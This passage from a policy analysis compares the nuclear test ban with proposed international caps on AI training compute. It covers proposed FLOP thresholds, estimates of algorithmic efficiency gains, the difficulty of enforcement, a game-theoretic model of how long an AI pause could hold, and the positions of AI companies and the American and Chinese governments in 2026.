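The Straits Times noted that some experts still want tests to make sure that ageing warheads are reliable. If the laboratories failed to certify an important type of warhead, this older objection to a test ban would immediately regain its force.

Yeaw said that low-yield tests give knowledge to countries that already have nuclear weapons, which is true up to a point. China has a much shorter test record than the United States, so hidden tests could help it improve its primaries. Its arsenal is also much larger than when the Academy's panel dismissed the danger in 2002. But testing on an equal basis would be a poor remedy for the United States. American scientists already have extensive data and would learn less from each explosion, while China could then test openly and at higher yields.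 The specialists Losey cited objected to renewed testing for this reason.

The complaint may be more about rules than knowledge. An American president may find it intolerable to keep a restriction that a rival breaks, even if the rival gains little by breaking it. Trump may also have been bargaining, since some experts saw his order as an attempt to press Xi into talks about China's growing arsenal. Better simulation can't address either motive. It can make small explosions less useful to the United States, but it can't stop China from carrying them out or prove that China isn't doing so.

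Better monitoring could partly solve this problem. The tunnel experiment and the network of stations that the treaty created were both attempts at this. Yeaw called the treaty a "fig leaf" because its monitors miss small tests. The treaty also allows inspections of suspected sites, but only once it is in force, and the United States and China are among the countries preventing that. An inspection of Lop Nur soon after June 2020 might have settled the question, but nobody could request one, partly because the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

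## How much AI progress a compute cap would leave

Unless it came with further rules, a compute cap would leave developers free to improve their algorithms, much as the test ban left the weapons laboratories free to experiment. The value of that freedom depends on where governments set the cap and how fast algorithms improve once nobody can train a larger model.

### The proposed limits

Training compute is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time they run, so a regulator can work it out before a run begins. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so laws and treaty drafts use compute as a stand-in for capability. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither rule limits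 the size of a run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements and found that most set lower thresholds than these two rules do.

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI much smarter than humans would cause human extinction. The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to open its code and data to inspectors and wait for written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Runs below 10²² would be unrestricted. Existing models could still be used, but nobody could put more than 10²³ FLOP into a run of post-training, the further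 training a model gets after its initial "pre-training".

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also puts the ban at 10²⁴. It is stricter in one respect, because it covers owning and using a model above the limit as well as building one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists later proposals for a ban at 10²⁵, from Al Ramiah and colleagues, and at 10²⁷, from Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and from *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti wrote with others.

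| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Supervision or licence above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁴ | 10²² |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵ | No separate limit |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. A cap at that level would have stopped DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴), DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), all of which anyone can download. A cap of 10²⁵ would have allowed these three but not the largest Llama 3.1 model, for which Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024.

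A cap of 10²⁷ operations would probably not have stopped any training run before 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimated that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. No reliable public figures exist for the leading closed models of 2026, but if the largest runs kept growing about fourfold a year, some have passed 10²⁷.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

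*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to measure algorithmic progress. One compares the compute needed by an older and a newer model with matching capabilities. The other compares the capabilities of an older and a newer model that used the same compute. Estimates of the first kind are usually given as a factor per year. A factor of 3 means that each year a developer needs a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same capabilities.

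An influential 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, using data on hundreds of language models, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. It put the total gain at about 22,000 times, which is closer to 2.5 times a year when spread evenly over the eleven years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated about 3.5 times a year, based on the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year.

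The range is this wide partly because the answer depends on which two models one compares. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, and it performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. That gap shows how far apart two companies can be at the same moment. Treating it as a month of progress would imply that efficiency improves more than 200-million-fold a year. Any estimate that rests on a few unusually efficient models has a milder version of this problem.

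The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The series appears to gain 63 percent in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, but nothing after the first step when compared with an ordinary transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only pre-training or to include better data and post-training, which have improved quickly in recent years.

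The estimates based on long runs of data range from about 2 to 3.5 a year, so 3 is a sensible default. Most of that data is from before 2024, so it doesn't rule out that progress has since become much faster.

### Closing a hundredfold gap

Suppose a leading model today took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and governments cap training at 10²⁴, a hundredth as much. If efficiency rises by a factor of *g* every year, a run at the cap will match that model after *t = log 100 / log g* years. If *g* is 3, a run at the cap after four years is equivalent to 81 × 10²⁴ FLOP at today's efficiency, and capped runs match the model about two months later.

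| Gain in efficiency per year | Years to match a 10²⁶ model under a 10²⁴ cap | Under a 10²⁵ cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 0.6 |

A leading AI company would spend these years trying to match its own old 10²⁶ model. Scher and colleagues' rules would let people keep using that model, so if training efficiency improved threefold each year, the company would have little reason to sell a newly pre-trained one until the fifth year.

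If governments instead set the cap at the size of the largest existing runs, developers would make progress from the start, but more slowly than they do now. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year and efficiency about threefold, so the effective compute of new models grows about twelvefold a year. A cap would stop the growth in training compute, which is the larger part, and leave the threefold gain in efficiency. Developers would then need about 2.3 years to make the advance they would make in one year without the cap. If efficiency grew 60-fold a year, they would need about 16 months.

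All of these figures assume that algorithms would improve as fast under a cap as they did without one.

### Whether past gains depended on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested part of this assumption by training small language models, with up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They removed modern components one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. For most components, it needed less than twice as much. All the improvements together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

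They then compared how LSTMs and transformers improve with more compute. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives an advantage of about 352 times. In total, the team could account for a gain of 3,360 times from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1 times a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period might be only about 20 times, or 1.3 times a year.

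The team warns that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. But they found the large gains at a budget less than a seventieth of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer at even the strictest cap could have used every improvement they studied to the full. For a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, their results suggest an annual gain closer to twofold than threefold, which would close the gap in the example in about six years. The weak gains apply to much smaller budgets, which would matter if governments kept lowering the cap.

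Their results also show that progress has been uneven. The transformer accounts for 72 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and everything else in eleven years amounts to less than a tenfold increase. Under a cap, leaders might see little improvement for years and then a jump. Estimates of the size of such a jump can also differ widely. Scher and colleagues credit the transformer with a factor of 7.2, about two years of average progress, while the estimate for 2023 budgets is 352.

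The 352 figure is uncertain because the team extrapolated from tiny models across several orders of magnitude, and a small error in the estimate of how fast LSTMs improve would change the result a lot. They also considered no innovations after 2023 and ran no experiments on training data.

### Whether researchers need large runs

A cap might slow the search for better algorithms as well as their use. An improvement that helps only in large models can look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers who can't run large tests may discard it. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. They recommended too little data, partly because they had worked with small models. A DeepMind team corrected the rule in 2022, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023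 budgets.

This argument is weaker against a cap on single runs than against a limit on all compute. Under a 10²⁴ cap, a company with enough chips could run hundreds of experiments at 10²⁴, the largest size anyone could legally use. It would miss methods that work only above the cap, but it couldn't use those anyway. The main loss would be lessons from very large models that also help smaller ones, for example when developers train a small model on the output of a large one.

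The total amount of compute for experiments may matter more. Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which algorithms improve according to

*dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ*

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute spent on experiments. *β* sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises, and *λ* sets how much extra experiments help. If *E* grows at a steady rate, so does *A*. If all research and training compute grows half as fast, the model predicts that the length of tasks AI can complete will also grow half as fast. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, the model predicts that AI will succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029.

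A cap on single runs would stop training compute from growing but leave *E* free to grow, so in this model algorithmic progress would continue. If governments also froze the number of chips, which they could do under Scher and colleagues' agreement by limiting chip production, *E* would level off. Then *A = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)*, where *g* is the growth rate at the moment of the freeze. Starting from 3 times a year (*g* = log 3 ≈ 1.1), the hundredfold gap would take about 8 years to close if *β* is 0.25, 16 years if it is 0.5 and 90 years if it is 1. These values of *β* are only illustrations, but the time depends far more on *β* than on whether the starting rate is 3 or 6 times a year.

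The evidence for the model is thin. One of its predictions was tested on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. Task length rose with training compute in nearly the same way in both families, although it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. This supports the link between training compute and capability but provides little evidence on whether experiments lead to better algorithms. The model also assumes that progress is limited by compute, not by the number or skill of researchers. If AI systems could do much of the research, that assumption might fail and progress could be much faster.

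### Gains after pre-training

Developers can also improve a model after its initial training. The main example is reasoning models, which are taught in post-training to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Berg (2025), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that this improves a model about as much as ten times the pre-training compute would, although reasoning models cost much more to run. At 3 times a year, algorithmic progress takes about two years to produce a tenfold gain.

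Subtracting those two years from the table would be wrong, because today's leading models already reason in this way and a smaller model would not get closer to them by adopting the method. A new technique with an equally large effect would shorten the catch-up only if it helped the capped model more than it helped today's leading models.

But if people may keep a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer can skip the catch-up by starting from it and spending up to 10²³ FLOP to improve it. Scher and colleagues set this lower cap on post-training because many powerful models are freely available and cannot be recalled. Their wording applies to each post-training run, so a developer could do one run after another unless the final rules count their compute together. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and could use only approved methods.

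A training cap does not limit the compute used to run a model. Barnett notes that a model that needs 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few, and that running it for longer can raise its performance. He thinks running models at a dangerous scale might be possible only in large data centres, which inspectors would be watching anyway. If smaller sites were enough, governments would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it, which is much harder.

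Under a fixed cap, a leader would therefore still make substantial progress, though how much is uncertain. That is a problem for people who want a cap for safety, because models trained at the legal limit would become more dangerous every year. Their proposals deal with this in two ways.

### Lowering the cap

Governments could lower the cap as algorithms improve, so that the best legal model stays about as capable as before. In Miotti's draft, the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. Heim and Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, think thresholds may need revision every couple of months. Scher and colleagues would let the head of a new technical body change a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

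If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 3 × 10²³ after one year and to 10²² after a little over four to offset the gains. At 60 times a year, it would have to reach 10²² in about 13 months. Governments would have to choose a rate even though experts' estimates differ by a factor of 20. If they assumed 3 and the true rate was 6, then after three years a legal training run would have eight times the effective compute they intended. If they assumed 60 and the true rate was 3, they would ban a lot of harmless work within a year.

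A lower cap would be harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten measure facilities in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. Satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 of them, because it uses around 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 looks much like a hospital or hotel from above, and 100 fit inside a shipping container. In one test, an automated method for finding data centres in satellite images missed four sites, all of which used less than 10 megawatts.

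Even the starting cap is hard to enforce by this method. Running at full speed, 10,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day, and 1,000 reach it in 12 days, so a site that satellites may miss could break the strictest proposed cap in under two weeks. Once the cap fell to 10²² FLOP, 16 chips costing about $500,000 could reach it in a week. Scher and colleagues would supervise every larger cluster, but with a threefold gain each year, the threshold for supervision would have to fall from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years.

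Besides satellites, investigators can use sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find chips, and a few companies make nearly all of the advanced ones. Of about 20 million AI chips in the world, Epoch AI has traced nearly 16 million to a known company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They conclude that tracking new chips should still work as the threshold falls, but finding hidden ones will not.

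A falling cap is meant to cancel the gains from better algorithms that a fixed cap would leave, so a leader that accepted a cap in the hope of continuing to improve would have to give up that hope. The lower limits would also apply to small companies and universities that the original cap did not affect.

### Banning the research

The alternative is to slow algorithmic progress. Article VIII of Scher and colleagues' draft would restrict research that significantly improves the training of general-purpose AI or greatly reduces the compute it needs. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on methods for spreading training across many small sites. A new international office would sort restricted research into a "controlled" class, which it would monitor, and a prohibited class. Medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specific applications would stay legal as long as they did not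 advance general abilities.

They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but give three reasons for it. If algorithms kept improving at the usual pace, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. A single discovery like the transformer could undo years of careful limits with no warning. Somebody might also find an approach to AI that needs far less compute than today's methods, which would make a compute cap irrelevant. Barnett, who works at the same institute, also thinks some restrictions on research would be needed to hold AI back for more than a few months.

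The draft would enforce the ban partly by limiting training runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list. Developers could freely test new ideas only in smaller runs, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some important ideas would look unremarkable at that scale. Inspectors from the United States and China could also interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

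Whether this is practical depends on how many people inspectors have to follow. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A large secret project would need many experts and chips, so intelligence agencies would probably notice it. A handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

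A ban on AI research would be hard to verify, like the ban on laboratory work that India wanted in 1996. Barnett points out that governments unwilling to show inspectors a military data centre will probably also refuse to show them a classified research programme. An honest government would have trouble proving that it had no such programme. Researchers could also move to a country that does not cooperate.

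A better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train a general one. Officials would have to judge whether a new method had both uses before anyone had tried it, and they might forbid useful work or let dangerous work through. The restrictions would also face legal challenges in some countries. The United States has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, and in 1979 it tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such a rule violates free speech.

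The ban would also have to come early. If AI systems learn to do AI research, watching human researchers would achieve much less, and governments would have to monitor every computer that could run such a system. Scher and colleagues therefore want the halt in place before anyone builds one. Deleting such a system afterwards would not be enough, according to Barnett, because its owner could hardly prove to a rival that no copy remained.

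## Whether AI leaders would accept a cap for the same reason

The American decision of 1995 suggests an argument for why a leader in AI might accept a compute cap:

1. The leader values the visible activity (test explosions or very large training runs) mainly because it protects the leader's position.
2. A less visible activity (simulation or better algorithms) can protect that position instead.
3. The leader is better than its followers at the less visible activity, and they cannot easily copy what makes it better.
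4. The leader can tell whether its followers have stopped the visible activity too.
5. The leader therefore gives up little by accepting the limit, and the limit holds its followers back.

Writers who compare test bans with limits on AI have mostly asked how inspectors could check compliance. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that with enough preparation the main problems would be no worse than the ones governments managed with nuclear weapons. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is less hopeful. He thinks governments can learn from arms control how to verify a limit, but that it cannot give them a shared interest in having one.

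Clinton's main reason for wanting a zero-yield ban was diplomatic, and stewardship only made the ban easier for the laboratories and the military to accept. At best, better algorithms would likewise make a compute cap easier to accept. AI leaders would still need another reason to want a cap, such as fear of losing control of their own systems.

### AI has no "good enough"

By 1995 the American military was not asking for new warheads. *A farewell to particles* (2023), a physicist's essay, claims that the American and Soviet search for new kinds of nuclear weapon had reached saturation before the treaty. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* (2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that a country that can already destroy its enemy's cities and bases gains little from a bigger bomb, but that there is no obvious point at which an AI system is intelligent enough.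 *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) also lists as one difference between AI and nuclear weapons that the advantages of AI do not plateau.

The exact equivalent of stewardship would be keeping existing models in working order. That is easy, but it would not satisfy any leading company, because a company has to keep improving its models to protect its position.

This creates a conflict that mostly did not arise with the test ban. A better algorithm makes the largest legal AI model more capable, whereas certifying a W76 warhead for another 20 years does not make it more destructive. The more progress the leader can still make under a cap, the more willing it should be to accept the cap, and the less the cap helps people who want it for safety.

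The conflict is milder if governments only want to slow AI down. Under a fixed cap at the size of today's largest training runs, AI would still progress, but more slowly. A leader could accept that, and regulators would have more time to study each new model. A falling cap or a ban on research would take away the progress that was supposed to persuade the leader to agree.

A warhead designer under the test ban cannot explode a new design to see if it works, but an AI developer can train a model within the cap and test it the same day. Better algorithms are therefore a much more powerful substitute for compute than simulation is for nuclear tests, and developers would not face the uncertainty that holds warhead designers back.

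### Algorithms spread more easily than test records

The United States kept its detailed test records to itself, but AI methods are harder to keep secret. OpenAI and DeepMind both published their rules for dividing compute between model size and data, so every competitor could use them. Researchers also take what they know to new employers. John Schulman, for example, co-founded OpenAI, then worked at Anthropic, and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

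Finished models are even easier to copy. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models (the numbers a model learns in training) take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares AI training with uranium enrichment because both need an input that is hard to produce and that governments could regulate. But it finds no obvious nuclear parallel to releasing model weights, which lets someone with moderate expertise skip the large training run.

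Leads in AI are similarly short. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

A compute cap could therefore deprive the leader of the advantage that followers find hardest to copy. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Without a cap, American companies can use their better chips to train models that Chinese companies cannot match. Under a low enough cap, both could train models of the same size, and the American lead would depend much more on methods that leak. The test ban, by contrast, preserved the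 leader's advantage.

American companies would keep some of the benefit of their chips. They could still run more experiments, which should help them find better algorithms, and serve more customers. But they would have to guard their methods much more closely.

### What monitors can see

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive particles, so other countries can often detect it from thousands of miles away. In 2023, Baker found no known major failures in the test ban's monitoring network and no clear violations of the ban. The United States has since accused China of a violation.

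A large training run is also fairly easy to notice. Daley notes that it needs many chips, a lot of power and close coordination, and that it leaves evidence before the model is finished. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a monitoring network for AI, partly modelled on the test ban's 337 monitoring facilities. It would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and unusual readings would lead to inspections. They want some inspections to start automatically, because governments have rarely demanded one when the suspect had a powerful protector.

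However, test-ban monitors use seismometers only to detect explosions, while data centres do many things besides training. To check whether a training run stayed under the limit, inspectors may need to see how the chips are connected and what they are computing. This could also reveal which sites do military work, or how a company organises its most valuable research.

Daley expects this to become a vicious circle. A government that fears spying gives inspectors less data, so its rival is less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspections, which makes the fear of spying worse. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. They had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

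Baker thinks governments could ease the problem by developing ways to check chips without exposing the data on them. He also suggests starting with a limited system and expanding it, since the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. That would take time. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades preparing the methods for the test ban's monitoring system, and AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons did.

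Research on algorithms is much harder to see than a training run, and the LessWrong post argues that improvements to algorithms leave no physical trace. Under a cap that leaves research legal, nobody would need to detect it, just as nobody had to police computer simulation under the test ban. But governments would not know how capable a rival's legal models were about to become, so even a leader that trusted its own algorithms could be surprised. As Daley puts it, a run that complies with the threshold could produce "an outcome the threshold was meant to prevent".

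### How long a pause could hold

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI. In his model, both countries stop research on more capable AI but continue safety research, and their stocks of chips keep growing. A pause is stricter than a compute cap, but the model is useful here because it relates the spread of algorithms to the time a leader has to respond to cheating.

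#### The follower

The follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. In the simplest version of the model, if the leader stops, the follower catches up after

*T = ln(1 + u) / δ*

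months. Here *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is how much faster diffusion was than the follower's own research when the leader stopped.

Gan takes a lead of about six months and a catch-up time of 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. For both to be true, most of the follower's progress must come from diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. In his full model, diffusion accounts for 81 percent of that progress at the start and closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. A follower that had kept pace through its own research alone would catch up in only six months, because that research would not slow down as the gap closed.

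Diffusion therefore keeps the leader's advantage small, but it also makes the follower dependent on the leader for new ideas. In Gan's example, a leader that devoted a constant share of just under one percent of its compute to capability research would stay ahead of a follower working at full speed. This supports the idea that a little continued research can protect a leader's position, although the leader would end up with almost no time to respond if something went wrong.

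#### The agreement

The two countries then decide whether to pause. Gan assigns invented values to the outcomes: 2.5 to each country if both pause, 3.2 to a country that secretly advances and isn't caught, 1.0 to each if both race, and 0.6 to a country that waits while its rival advances. Without monitoring, both would race, even though each would be better off if both paused.

Monitors have to discover cheating before the cheater has caught up, so that the other country can restart its own programme. If they make *m* discoveries a month on average and have *w* months to act, they catch a cheater in time with probability *1 − e^(−mw)*. For these values, cheating stops being worthwhile when *m* is at least *0.383 / w*. Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Pausing is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than about 0.056 discoveries a month.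 Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 6.89 months.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret. Chips accumulate during the pause, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. It drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on policing the agreement costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries.

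If both countries also commit to equal safety research and can verify it, the pause becomes safer and more valuable to them, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts until month 31.8. The period the model covers ends there, because the planned 36-month pause is so close to over that the leader will restart before a cheater could catch up. The 31.8 figure therefore doesn't mean that the agreement breaks down in that month.

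| Change to Gan's example | Catch-up time the agreement needs (months) | Last month it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Equal, verified safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never starts |
| Compute doubles every 3 months, not every 6 | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Leader expects 55 percent of control after a race, not half | 8.94 | 10.8 |
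| Follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | 6.89 | Never starts |

The last row is the most worrying for an agreement between the United States and China. The closer the two countries are in compute, the less time each has to respond to cheating. China's growing supply of its own chips would therefore make a pause harder to keep, unless monitoring became cheaper.

#### How far to trust the dates

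Gan presents the figures as an illustration, and they are very sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. He also replaces the invented risks with those of the scenario behind the model, which gives a full-speed race a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At first, the leader would then rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart isn't credible, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, pausing is worth so little that the agreement lasts a few days.

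The standard for deterrence is also low. At the start of the pause, monitors need to catch only 32 percent of secret advances in time to make cheating unattractive on average. Catching 90 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for. Senators who rejected the test ban because they feared cheating would probably not have accepted a 32 percent chance of catching it.

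The model also assumes that a country gains something important as soon as it overtakes the frozen leader. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

A compute cap that left research free would probably also give less protection over time. As algorithms improved, a hidden data centre of a given size could train a more capable model, so secretly exceeding the cap would bring an advantage sooner. Some of those improvements would come from the leader's own legal research and then spread to the follower. Gan finds that halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3. A leader that accepted a cap would therefore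 have good reason to keep its methods secret.

### Who could call a cap discriminatory

Those behind in AI could object that a cap favours whoever is already ahead, much as India objected to the test ban. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, companies that had already trained models above the limit could keep using them, while nobody else could ever train one.

China would have good evidence that Washington wants to stay ahead. On 16 November 2026 the American Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips rented in other countries. Suppliers now need permission to sell to data centres that would rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 advanced Nvidia chips provide, according to Voice of America's Ukrainian service (2026). The next day a spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security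 too far and breaking agreements between the two countries. In the same week Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

Yet a cap might suit China better than the present situation, because it would stop American companies from using their better chips to train larger models. China would have a stronger complaint if the United States proposed a cap while keeping its chip restrictions. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, casts doubt on whether Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead, or whether Washington would accept a freeze it could not verify.

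Countries without large models of their own are closer to India's position in 1996. The November rule also requires licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve many of the runs these countries could still carry out. The NPT offered countries without nuclear weapons the use of nuclear power in return, as a speaker explains in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* An AI treaty would probably need a comparable offer, such as access to the most capable models for civilian work.

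India could not obtain American test data, but these countries can download and use open models. Their objection would therefore be strongest if a cap also restricted people from releasing or improving open models.

Start-ups are already complaining about other proposed rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford audits that small ones cannot. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder, said they would let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. Neither complaint fits a high compute cap, which would restrict the largest companies first and leave most start-ups alone. The complaints would fit better if governments kept lowering the cap until it reached small companies.

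Followers might also hurry to train large models before a cap took effect, as China and France hurried to test before they signed the treaty. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, another LessWrong post, suggests that Chinese companies would find it easier to accept an agreement to release new models less often. It compares this with the first Soviet-American limits on missiles, when the Soviet Union was slightly behind but preferred a freeze to an arms race it might lose. Release dates are easy to check, but a company can use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it, so the agreement could slow products more than research.

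### What companies and governments have said

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for a specific limit.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed the idea (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. The public also seemed receptive. In a poll published by early October, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast (josefely 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*).

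The companies went further on 30 November, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. By then, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law.

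| Who | Position by early December 2026 | What it would limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Laws to slow AI that builds its successors | Use of new models in AI research, and dangerous training or releases |
| OpenAI | Shared thresholds, with proof of safeguards before each one | How far AI surpasses humans |
| Google DeepMind | Support for Britain's call for a global pact | Loss of human control |
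| Microsoft | "No path forward without regulation" | Not specified |
| American government | Keep the lead over China | Chips for Chinese companies, and military AI acting alone |
| Chinese government | Cooperate on AI security risks | Military AI acting alone, and loss of human control |

No AI leader has accepted a cap on its own training compute. The American government restricts compute for its rivals, and it can also restrain its own companies. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. That order limited the use of finished models, not the size of training runs.

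The two governments have agreed on little so far. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Xi also told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the military agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition between the two countries.

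Anthropic has come closest to giving up large training runs. It delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). Smaller research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)). This fits the parallel with stewardship on a small scale, because a leader postponed its most visible activity while continuing less visible work. But the delay is temporary and Anthropic chose its length.

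Amodei's main proposal would slow one of the fastest ways to find better algorithms, a method the parallel assumes a leader would want to keep. He wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work. The employees' statement in July also concerned automated AI research. People at the leading companies seem to fear that progress in algorithms could get out of hand, whereas nobody at Los Alamos worried that simulation would work too well.

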